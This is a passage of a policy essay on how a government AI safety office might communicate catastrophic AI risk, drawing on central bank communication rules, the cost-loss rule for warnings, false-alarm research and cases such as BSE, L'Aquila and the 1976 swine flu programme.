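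An accurate statement can also cause the harm it describes. In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency funding. The Bank confirmed the support the next morning, and customers queued outside branches for days to withdraw their savings. Withdrawing was sensible for each customer, because a bank that has lent out most of its deposits can't repay everyone at once. The run stopped after Alistair Darling, then chancellor, promised that the government would guarantee the deposits.

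An official might keep quiet about AI because a warning could sink share prices, frighten people into doing something harmful, or persuade a rival state to build faster. Central bankers have been working on a similar problem for decades.

### The working rules

Both central banks set interest rates by committee and announce the decision in one text. In November 2026 the Bank of England's nine-member committee voted 8–1 to raise its rate to 4 per cent, and everyone learned of the decision and the dissent at the same time. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) notes that the dissenting member wanted 4.25 per cent.

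The Federal Reserve's *FOMC Policy on External Communications of Committee Participants* (2026) lets participants in rate-setting meetings explain their own views between meetings, including in interviews. They may not predict what the committee will decide or describe individual colleagues' views. They should also avoid sharing their own views privately with anyone who could profit from them, unless those views are already public.

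Fed economists who advise the committee have less freedom. They can publish research, but when they comment on monetary policy they have to make clear that the comments are solely their own responsibility. They should not give opinions on future decisions.

Fed policymakers say nothing in public about the economy from the second Saturday before a meeting until the Thursday after it, though the Fed keeps releasing its regular statistics. The Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods* lists the current quiet period as 28 November to 10 December 2026.

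Since 2012, the Fed has also published a chart called the dot plot four times a year. Each policymaker anonymously marks on it the interest rate they think appropriate at the end of this year and the next few. The chart can show disagreement that an average would hide. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 nine policymakers wanted a higher rate by the end of the year, eight wanted no change and one wanted a cut.

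The Bank of England's best-known device was the fan chart, introduced in 1996. It showed the most likely path for inflation, surrounded by shaded bands that widened further into the future. The Bank meant the bands to contain the outcome 90 times in 100, and the chart did not show where the other ten would fall. Bernanke thought fan charts had weak foundations and the public paid them little attention. He recommended replacing them with a discussion of risks and a record of past errors, and the Bank accepted all 12 of his recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. Alan Taylor, who sits on the Bank's rate-setting committee, disagrees in *Central reservations* (2026). He praises the charts for reminding people how fragile forecasts are, but accepts that the Bank had no companion tool for discussing extreme events.

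That gap would matter a lot for AI. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent still thinks the most likely outcome is no catastrophe, so an office that published only its most likely forecast would sound reassuring. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe could fall outside the bands.

| Practice | Closest form of statement | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision in one text | Institutional judgement | The committee also sets the policy |
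| Published dissents | Reporting the spread | The experts are the people deciding |
| "My own views" speech | Personal candour | The speaker may not predict the decision |
| Quiet period | Silence | Everyone knows when it will end |
| Dot plot | Reporting the spread | The views are about policy, not only facts |
| Fan chart | Institutional judgement | It gives probabilities but not for extremes |

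### Forecasts and promises

In August 2011 the Fed announced that it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low at least until the middle of 2013. A business owner who took this as a promise that borrowing would stay cheap even if the economy recovered might expand, while one who took it as a forecast that the economy would be weak for two more years might cut back.

In 2012 Jeffrey Campbell and three colleagues at the Chicago Fed distinguished two kinds of guidance. "Odyssean" guidance commits the speaker to a future action, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast, while "Delphic" guidance only predicts, like the oracle at Delphi. When the Fed's signals pointed to higher rates than people had expected, professional forecasters tended to lower their predictions of unemployment. Higher rates should raise unemployment, so the forecasters apparently took the signal to mean that the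 Fed had good news about the economy that they lacked.

AISI's statements can only be Delphic, meaning that they forecast without committing to act, because it has no power over AI companies. A prime minister can do both. When Andy Burnham read out a forecast about control of AI and proposed guardrails in the same appearance, a company could have concluded that rules were coming and rushed to do its biggest training runs first. That would make the forecast more likely to come true. An office that leaves policy out of its statements reduces this risk but can't remove it, because everybody knows that ministers read its work.

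### When everyone hears the same signal

The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued in 2002 that public information can do harm even when it is honest and fairly accurate. In their model, each person has a private estimate of some fact and hears a public one. People want to be right, but they also want to act like everyone else, as investors do when a share is worth whatever others will pay for it.

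Each person gives the public estimate a weight of α / (α + β(1 − r)), where α is the precision of the public estimate, β is the precision of the private one, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching each other. Suppose the two estimates are equally precise. If people don't care about matching (r = 0), they give the public estimate half the weight, which is correct. If r is 0.5 they give it two-thirds, and if r is 0.75 they give it four-fifths. They overweight it because it helps them predict what other people are likely to do as well as what is true. An error in the public estimate affects everyone in the same way, while errors in private estimates tend to cancel out across a crowd.

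Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist, replied in 2006 that the model favours openness. Making the public estimate more precise does harm only if r is above 0.5 and people's private information is at least eight times as precise as the public estimate, so that its typical errors are nearly three times smaller. A public estimate is also better than none whenever it is at least as precise as what people already know.

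Most citizens know far less about frontier models than AISI does, so under this model they gain from hearing its estimate. AI companies are a harder case because they may know more than AISI about their own systems, and they watch each other closely. Even so, AISI's estimate would do damage only if it were much worse than the companies' own.

The model assumes, however, that people know how precise the public estimate is. If listeners think AISI's figure is a measurement when it is closer to a guess, they will rely on it even more than Morris and Shin feared. This is a good reason to state low confidence prominently, but a weak reason to withhold the figure.

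### How markets react

Central bankers' words move markets, often more than their decisions do. In 2005 Refet Gürkaynak, Brian Sack and Eric Swanson found that the Fed's statements, rather than its changes to interest rates, accounted for more than three-quarters of the explainable movement in five- and ten-year government bond yields around its meetings. In 2008 Alan Blinder and four colleagues surveyed the wider literature and concluded that communication moves markets and makes rate decisions easier to predict, but they found no agreement on the best way to communicate.

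One disagreement is about whether a committee should speak with a single voice. In a 2007 paper, Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher compared three central banks from 1999 to 2004. Fed policymakers expressed individual views in public but mostly voted together. Bank of England policymakers presented a common view in public but voted more independently, while those at the European Central Bank spoke and decided as a group. Markets predicted the Fed's and the European Central Bank's decisions about equally well, and responded about equally well to their officials' statements. So a government AI office can probably let its experts disagree in public without confusing people, provided it's still clear what the office has decided.

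The same two economists found in 2009 that statements made in the days before a Fed meeting, when officials should have been silent, moved short-term interest rates three to four times as much as statements at other times. Those statements also made markets more volatile. Both findings suggest that the quiet period is useful.

The closest evidence on official warnings of rare disasters is a 2014 study by Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher of how stock markets responded to central banks' comments on financial stability. They used software to score the tone of more than 1,000 reports and speeches by 37 central banks over 14 years. The regular reports moved share prices, sometimes for a long time, and tended to reduce volatility. Speeches and interviews had little effect in calm times but a substantial one during the financial crisis.

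If this holds for AI, a scheduled report is a safer way to deliver bad news than a minister's interview during an emergency. But governors choose when to speak and may say more about danger when markets are already falling, so part of the difference may come from timing rather than format. The economists also measured share prices, which are weak evidence of how the public would react to a warning that everyone might die, and calm markets don't show that a report was right.

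### Reassurance and a forecasting failure

In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the wider impact of problems in subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit, "seems likely to be contained". The US was in recession by the end of the year, and in 2008 the government had to rescue much of the financial system.

The Fed chair hedged, but he gave no probability and didn't say how bad things would be if he was wrong. Announcing a one in five chance of a banking crisis might have started one, so his listeners couldn't tell how much of his statement was judgement and how much was an attempt to keep people calm. Once people know an official would reassure them either way, they learn nothing from the reassurance. A government that hid its worries about AI to prevent panic would lose the ability to reassure people later.

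The Bank of England made a different mistake after the pandemic. It first treated the rise in inflation as temporary, probably because it was too confident that people still expected low inflation, according to Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review*. In effect, it overestimated how much its own promises would help keep inflation low. Inflation went on to reach 11 per cent.

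The Bank then asked Bernanke for his review. He found that its forecasts had got much worse, but that those of other central banks and British forecasters had worsened about as much, largely because nobody foresaw the shocks to energy and supply chains. He was more critical of how the Bank made its forecasts. Key software was out of date, the main economic model had significant shortcomings, and staff built each forecast by making small adjustments to the last one, which made it harder to notice that the economy had changed. AISI would run the same risk of missing a change, and it would have almost no data to prompt a rethink.

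*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. Taylor cites the Bank's own evaluation from January 2026, in which staff put the actual energy prices and other global changes into the old models and found that these changes explained much of the biggest error. He concedes that for a year from February 2025 the forecasts erred persistently in one direction. Outsiders can debate the Bank's accuracy only because it published forecasts they could check.

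### Changes since 2025

The two central banks have recently moved in opposite directions. Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May 2026, thinks that markets rely too much on the Fed's hints about its next move and that these hints limit policymakers' choices. At his first meeting, in June, the committee's statement shrank to 132 words from 341 in April and dropped any such hints, according to *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026). Warsh also declined to submit an interest-rate forecast, so the Fed's dot plot had 18 dots instead of 19. The S&P 500 fell 1.2 per cent that day, and one analyst told Rugaber that less guidance might raise mortgage rates by perhaps a quarter of a percentage point.

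Warsh is practising something close to positional neutrality on interest rates by leaving his dot off the Fed's chart of rate projections. But the public can see that his dot is missing, and can see the 18 others. When a minister declines to say how likely an AI catastrophe is, nobody publishes the estimates of colleagues who have one.

The Fed will also vote on rates less often, because one of its eight meetings in 2027, and two in 2028, will be for strategy only (Warsh, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). William English, a former senior Fed official, objected to combining fewer votes with fewer words. "The longer the gap, the more communication does matter," he said (Raw Story, *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets*, 2026). Donald Kohn, a former vice-chair, added that markets can't adjust in advance to worries the Fed never voices.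 Both comments seem to apply to AISI, which has no fixed dates for publishing its view of catastrophic risk.

The Bank of England has begun to say more publicly. In October 2025 it said that its meeting minutes would give each of the nine rate-setters space to explain their own view (Reuters, 2025). In April 2026, with war in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, it published three scenarios for the economy and no central forecast.

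Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, thinks this has gone too far because scenarios encourage members to look for one that matches their own view, "to the detriment of the collective view", according to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy* (2026). In Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*, former rate-setters defended the approach as suited to very uncertain times. Taylor objects that scenarios don't show how probable each outcome is. That is a more serious problem for AI, where the public lacks a sense of the likelihoods. Three vivid stories about 2040, one of them ending in extinction, would leave listeners free to believe whichever they liked.

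### The Bank of England's warning on frontier AI

The Bank of England now warns about AI much as it warns about debt. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, wrote in the July edition of the Bank's twice-yearly *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased risks related to cyberattacks and disruption. The committee drew partly on AISI's tests, according to UK Finance (2026), a trade body.

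The committee went further on 26 November, writing in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated "the challenges in aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". It also examined how AI agents might amplify market swings when many respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

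This is an institutional judgement on a mild form of loss of control. In the summary, the committee says that the threat has become more prominent but gives no probability. In July it also said it was unclear whether better AI favoured attackers or defenders, according to teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*.

Individual officials at the Bank have spoken more freely. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 in August that risks from frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). In June, five months before the committee's text, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, advocated in her own name for AI agents to have their own rules. She signalled that these would be needed because it is unrealistic to expect a human to check everything the agents do.

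In May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement warning about AI-driven cyberattacks. It included advice that bank managers could act on immediately, such as adopting automated defences.

None of this concerns extinction, which is far outside the Bank's job. But on a date it had fixed in advance, and without a prime minister asking, the committee warned the public about trouble controlling AI agents. Four days later, AISI's directors needed Burnham's request before they could publish a warning on the subject they specialise in.

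### What an official alarm about AI could set off

An alarm about AI could move markets. The Bank of England estimates that the largest technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8 per cent of all borrowing by highly rated companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports Bailey's view that AI investment endangers financial stability if public trust weakens. A government statement that AI might kill everyone could weaken that trust a lot.

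The risk of moving markets is a reason for officials to be careful how they announce a danger, but a poor reason to keep quiet. Investors who don't know a technology is dangerous will misprice it, and the correction will probably be worse if it comes later. A sudden crash could still hurt ordinary savers, so an office should avoid surprising markets with an offhand remark.

A panic like the run on Northern Rock seems less likely with AI. A bank run depends on people being able to protect themselves at everyone else's expense, such as by getting to the front of the queue. Most people have nothing to withdraw from AI except shares. They also have no equivalent of Darling's guarantee to reassure them, so they are more likely to react with dread and fatalism. Those are real harms, but they don't make the catastrophe more likely.

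The strongest argument that warnings of catastrophe can be self-fulfilling is that they could start a race between states, which could make it more likely. A rival government that hears AI could end humanity also hears that AI is extremely powerful. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee that eventually led to the Manhattan Project, and the US built the bomb, though Germany never came close to building one. Donald Trump appeals to the same fear when he argues that slowing AI development would hand China the advantage.

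Loss of control differs from a bomb because it would also destroy the country that built the system. Suppose that getting to advanced AI first is worth 100 to a state and that losing control costs it 1,000, whoever builds the AI. Suppose also that two racing states are equally likely to win. These invented numbers give the value of each choice:

| What the state believes | Value of racing | Value of holding back |
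|---|---|---|
| No rival is racing, and the chance of losing control is 2% | 78 | 0 |
| No rival is racing, and the chance is 10% | −10 | 0 |
| No rival is racing, the chance is 10%, and AI is worth 300 | 170 | 0 |
| A rival will race anyway, and the chance is 10% either way | −55 | −100 |
| A rival will race anyway, and joining in raises the chance from 10% to 20% | −160 | −100 |

Between the first two rows, the state learns only that the danger is greater, and it stops wanting to race. In the third row, the same warning also convinces it that AI is worth three times as much, and it races harder than before. In the fourth row, the state fully accepts the danger but races anyway, because holding back alone doesn't make it any safer. In the last row, the state believes its own racing adds to the danger, so it would rather hold back.

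An official who worries about a race should therefore be most careful with statements about how much power AI will bring, which governments make all the time. Accurate statements about loss of control, especially about how rushing makes it more likely, should slow a race if they have any effect. This is only a simple model, and a real government might distrust a rival's warning or think it is a trick.

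Public silence wouldn't prevent the race anyway. Einstein's letter was private, and Roosevelt acted on it. Large states can probably guess much of what AISI thinks from published research.

### Which rules an AI office could use

A central bank can speak with authority partly because it has advantages that AISI lacks. The Bank of England has a 2 per cent inflation target, an interest rate it can change at its next meeting, and decades of published forecasts. AISI has a broad purpose, no control over AI companies, and no record of forecasting catastrophes.

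Publishing an agreed text on a fixed date, with the number of dissenters, requires none of those advantages. Anonymous dots on a chart of probabilities would suit AISI better than named dissents, because an AISI scientist works for a government department and might be penalised for an unwelcome estimate, whereas outside members of the Bank's committee serve fixed terms and expect to disagree in public. Twenty dots would also show at a glance whether the institute was split, though the chart would need a scale that separated 1 per cent from 0.01 per cent.

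The disclaimer would help people like Jade Leung, whose remark about what keeps her awake sounded like the institute's opinion. The institute could adopt the Fed's staff rule almost unchanged, so that a scientist could publish research on the odds of catastrophe under her own name but not comment on a bill before Parliament.

Private conversations also need a rule, since AISI tests products whose safety affects companies' value. According to The Straits Times, Burnham's office said he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, two days before his warning. Under a rule like the Fed's, he could have asked them for information but could not have told them what he was about to say.

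The Fed's quiet period would suit AISI poorly. It works for the Fed because everyone knows the date of the next decision and can wait. AISI makes no such decisions, an AI emergency could happen in any week, and a minister could extend a quiet period to hide bad news. A few days of silence before each scheduled report would do little harm, as long as officials broke it to warn of an urgent danger.

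AISI can start building a record now with forecasts that resolve quickly. It already measures the length of cyber tasks that models can finish unaided. It could publish a forecast range for that length six months ahead, then report how far off it was, as the Bank does with inflation. Nobody outside the institute can currently tell whether events that its scientists call 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. Such a record would show this, though a good record on cyber tasks wouldn't prove that the scientists can predict extinction.

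## When a warning is worth giving

An office with a sound estimate of a danger still has to decide whether the estimate is high enough to justify warning people who haven't asked. Meteorologists have used a simple rule for this since the 1920s. Suppose C is the burden of acting on a warning, such as lost work or a night away from home, and L is the loss that acting prevents if the event happens. If the probability of the event is p, the average loss from not warning people is pL. The forecaster should therefore warn when pL is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L.

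If acting on a warning costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, a warning is worth giving when the probability of the loss is above 2 per cent. At 3 per cent, 97 of every 100 warnings will be false alarms, but people will still be better off, because acting on all 100 costs 100 and prevents losses of 150.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false. On these figures, the villagers were wrong to give up on him after two or three false alarms.

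The same reasoning applies to earthquake alerts. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* points out that an alert system is worth having only if missing an earthquake is worse than giving a false alert, so its users have to accept some false alerts.

### When people stop listening

The basic rule assumes that everyone acts on a warning. If only a share q of people act, a warning saves q(pL − C) compared with silence. That amount is positive whenever p is above C/L, so the threshold stays at 2 per cent even if nine in ten people ignore the warning.

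The threshold does rise if a warning does harm even when people ignore it, for example by causing dread or a fall in share prices. If that harm is F, the probability has to exceed C/L + F/(qL). If F is 0.5 and half of people act on the warning, the threshold in the example doubles to 4 per cent.

The probability of disaster needed to justify a warning can rise much further if a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning. Suppose that 80 per cent of people act on today's warning, but only 60 per cent will act on the next one if today's is false. Suppose also that the next danger will be much clearer, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If everyone acted on that next warning, it would save 0.5 × 50 − 1, or 24, so losing a fifth of the public would reduce the saving by 4.8. This loss occurs only if today's alarm is false, which has a probability of 1 − p. Warning today is therefore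 worthwhile when 0.8(50p − 1) is greater than 4.8(1 − p), or when p is above 12.5 per cent.

| Assumption (C = 1, L = 50) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Everyone acts on warnings | 2% |
| 80% act, and false alarms change nothing | 2% |
| A false alarm cuts the share to 60%, and the next danger has a 50% chance | 12.5% |
| The same, but officials explain the false alarm and the share falls only to 70% | 7.5% |
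| A false alarm cuts the share to 60%, and the next danger has a 4% chance | 2.5% |

Holding back a warning to save credibility makes sense only if a much clearer signal will come later, while there is still time to act on it. AISI's directors told Andy Burnham that evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI might appear only once the acceleration was under way. If they are right, an official who waits for a better moment to warn about loss of control may never get one.

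Roulston and Smith built a fuller model, in which more people comply when forecasters warn less often. For a danger with a C/L of 1 per cent, the best threshold for warning in one case was about 30 per cent, and using it cut the expected cost by more than half. They suggest that intolerance of false alarms might justify the practice of the UK Met Office, which then waited for a 60 per cent chance before giving early warnings of severe weather. But the savings were large only when confident forecasts were common. Raising the threshold saved less than 5 per cent when such forecasts were rare and people had little tolerance for false alarms. AI catastrophe is more like this second case, since nobody expects a series of 90 per cent forecasts.

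### How much a false alarm costs

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers have used them to study whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal. They had no data on whether people ignored the warnings, so that explanation is an inference.

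Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of each event what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. By my reading of their coefficients, a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of taking protective action. But the respondents hardly seemed to notice false alarms. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, in areas where most warnings were false. People seem unlikely to be put off by false alarms they haven't noticed, so some other feature of those counties may explain part of the result.

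Other surveys have produced conflicting results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern US and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, but that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. In a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, which PreventionWeb summarises in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, those who thought flood warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate, though the effect was weaker among those who felt relieved or pleased when nothing happened.

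A single false alarm seems to do little damage to people's willingness to heed later warnings. In October 2024 Israel's earthquake system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and sent its first public alert to more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found that most still wanted to follow the system's alerts. Respondents were less forgiving of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts, perhaps because they had lived with real missiles for a year. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as before, but that this does not extend to repeated false alarms.

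The best experimental evidence comes from a game about icy roads, described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had 354 students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if they froze, so salting was worthwhile on average when the chance of freezing was above 20 per cent. Students whose computer adviser gave false alarms 68 per cent of the time followed its advice less often and made worse decisions than students whose adviser did so 64 per cent of the time. The effect was moderate, and *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports that lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling students the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

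American forecasters have chosen to give fewer warnings instead. In 2017, the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that they had raised their threshold for warnings, and so missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to shelter. Simmons defended the change to the newspaper, but he and Sutter had found that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm, which suggested that forecasters couldn't save lives by trading one for the other.

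This evidence suggests that one well-explained false alarm would do an AI office little harm, and that the office should give the public a probability rather than a bare "warning". None of the studies tested a warning about a danger people have never experienced, or one that requires more of them than going to the basement.

### Unlimited losses

The threshold, C/L, shrinks as L grows. If human extinction counts as an unlimited loss, the threshold is zero, and an official should warn about any route to extinction that isn't strictly impossible, a conclusion almost nobody accepts.

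Whether a warning is worth giving depends partly on how likely it is to prevent the loss. Suppose the disruption from a warning about AI is as bad as 1,000 deaths, and that if extinction is coming, the warning has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing it. With eight billion people alive, the warning would then save eight million lives on average. It is therefore worth giving if the probability of extinction is above 1,000 divided by eight million, or 0.0125 per cent. On these invented figures, Yann LeCun's estimate of under 0.01 per cent is below the threshold, while the median researcher's estimate of 5 per cent in AI Impacts' survey is 400 times the threshold.

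Unlimited losses can also appear on both sides. Someone could argue that advanced AI will stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, so slowing its development also risks an unlimited loss. If both losses are infinite, their ratio is undefined.

The practical objection is that people would soon stop listening to an official who warned about every conceivable catastrophe. In Roulston and Smith's model, a warning threshold of zero leads to constant warnings, which nobody follows.

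Volcanoes show how the rule works when the loss is terrible but finite. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) used years of seismic records from five volcanoes to estimate how much forecasts would have saved. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, closing the trails at each alert would have cut losses by about 90 per cent, despite 40 false alarms. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where 22 people died in 2019, forecasts could have cut losses by more than 30 per cent. But warning as often as possible wasn't the best policy there, because false alarms cost too much at low alert thresholds.

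These savings depend on people obeying every alert, and on the researchers' assumptions about the cost of a false alarm and of a death. The most useful finding for AI is that at Ruapehu, a New Zealand volcano with ski fields, the forecasts had cost more by the end of the period than doing nothing would have. Ardid and colleagues attribute this to a long spell without a harmful eruption, and warn that such a spell may be a sign of growing risk rather than safety.

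### Who decides how sure is sure enough

The threshold depends on C and L, which both depend on what people value. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists therefore can't keep values out of their work. This problem, known as inductive risk, arises because no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". People should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

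Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had set the limit at a risk of about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, said the calculations had ruled out such a reaction. Whichever account is right, the median AI researcher's 5 per cent is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit.

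One reply is that scientists should report only the probability and let others decide whether it is high enough. Rudner answered that this doesn't avoid the problem, because a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. His argument seems too quick, since someone can hold an estimate without accepting it as a fact. But announcing an estimate in public is still an act that may do harm if the estimate is wrong.

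Heather Douglas, the philosopher who revived the argument, bases it on scientists' responsibility. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and related work, she uses the example of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. If scientists wrongly call them highly carcinogenic, regulators will shut down useful businesses, and if scientists wrongly clear them, people will get cancer. She argues that scientists should weigh those harms because their word carries authority.

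Betz (2013) replies in *In defence of the value free ideal* that advisers can avoid declaring that dioxins do or don't cause cancer by giving a range, varying their assumptions to show how the answer changes, or saying that an outcome is possible on current knowledge. If they weaken a claim enough, it becomes as certain as the claim that plutonium is toxic. Politicians can then choose the threshold, which Betz thinks is their job in a democracy. He takes the climate panel's guidance on stating likelihood and confidence as his model.

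The philosopher Katie Steele reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012). Advisers have to express their beliefs in the form their audience expects, and a fixed vocabulary rarely matches those beliefs exactly. An adviser whose own estimate runs from 8 to 12 per cent must choose between "very unlikely", which stops at 10 per cent, and "unlikely", which runs up to 33. The first might lull people and the second might alarm them, so the choice depends on which mistake the adviser thinks is worse.

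Betz is right that an office can avoid claiming more than it knows, but its advice may then be no more useful to a minister than the "could" in AISI's letter was to Burnham. Betz concedes that the charge that overly careful advice gets ignored deserves investigation. An office can reduce the problem by publishing numbers instead of words, since no single rounding decision then matters much. Dressel's *Inductive risk* describes the ideal as avoiding significant value judgements "as much as possible", and an office could meet that standard.

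This undermines the idea that a silent official has made no value judgement. An official who says that the evidence isn't yet strong enough to comment has judged that a false alarm would be worse than a late warning, whether or not she noticed. Betz's method helps her decide what to say, but not when to speak unprompted. She also has a personal reason to set the threshold for warning too high, because a false alarm could damage her career, while a missed catastrophe would mostly harm the public and, if it caused extinction, leave nobody to blame her. It would be better for Parliament to set the threshold in advance, for example by requiring AISI to report any risk of mass death that it estimates at more than one in 1,000.

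### Reassurance that failed

In February 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood told the British government it was "most unlikely" that BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle, would affect human health. It added that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the first part for years. In May 1990 John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, and the human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

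An inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote. The government had been so anxious to prevent an overreaction that it ran a "campaign of reassurance", which Phillips called a mistake. The campaign also weakened the government's precautions. Ministers had banned the riskiest parts of cattle from human food in 1989, but nobody properly told the people who had to enforce the ban that lives might depend on it, and enforcement was lax.

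Southwood's advice gave both a low probability and a large loss, and the cost-loss rule needs both. Ministers repeated the probability but left out the loss. Rishi Sunak also used the words "most unlikely" when he spoke about losing control of AI in 2023, but he mentioned both the low probability and the severity of the loss.

In L'Aquila, a town in central Italy, small earthquakes went on for months in early 2009, and a local technician alarmed people by predicting a big one. On 31 March the civil protection agency brought members of a national risk commission to the town. The seismologists thought a large earthquake unlikely but said they could not exclude one. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the agency's deputy head, had told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, which was bad science. Six days later an earthquake killed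 309 people. Relatives of some victims testified that their families usually went outdoors after a tremor but had stayed in that night because officials had reassured them.

The courts took years to decide who was responsible:

- In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter, and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than prosecutors had requested.
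- In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which it suspended.
- In November 2015 Italy's highest court upheld both decisions.
- In 2016 a court acquitted Guido Bertolaso, the head of the agency, in a separate trial. In a recorded phone call he had described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public.

Italian prosecutors accused seven people of giving the public incomplete and falsely reassuring information before an earthquake, but many newspapers reported that Italy had convicted scientists for failing to predict it.

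The cost-loss rule probably didn't justify evacuating L'Aquila. The tremors had made a large earthquake far more likely than usual, but the chance on any given day was still well under 1 per cent. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi concluded in 2010 that evacuation in such cases is rarely worth its cost, and that precautions should focus on the weakest buildings. But a probability too low to justify an evacuation doesn't justify telling people they are safe. De Bernardinis could have said, "A big earthquake is unlikely but more likely than usual, and if your house is old you may prefer to sleep elsewhere." People could then have decided for themselves how much risk to accept.

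### Alarms that came to nothing

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine flu that looked related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people starting in October, but the virus never spread beyond the base. The government stopped the program in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

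Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated for the next administration, found that the scientists behind the plan had privately put the chance of a pandemic at about 2 to 20 per cent, but nobody had asked them for numbers. By the time the advice reached the budget office, the health secretary was writing that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

The scientists' odds would have justified preparing. A 2 per cent chance of a million deaths is 20,000 expected deaths, against a few hundred cases of paralysis. The mistake was to commit in March to vaccinating everybody, without setting a date to reconsider. By October the virus had failed to spread for months, so the probability of a million deaths was much lower. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, came to favour making the flu vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which would have cost little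 if the alarm was false.

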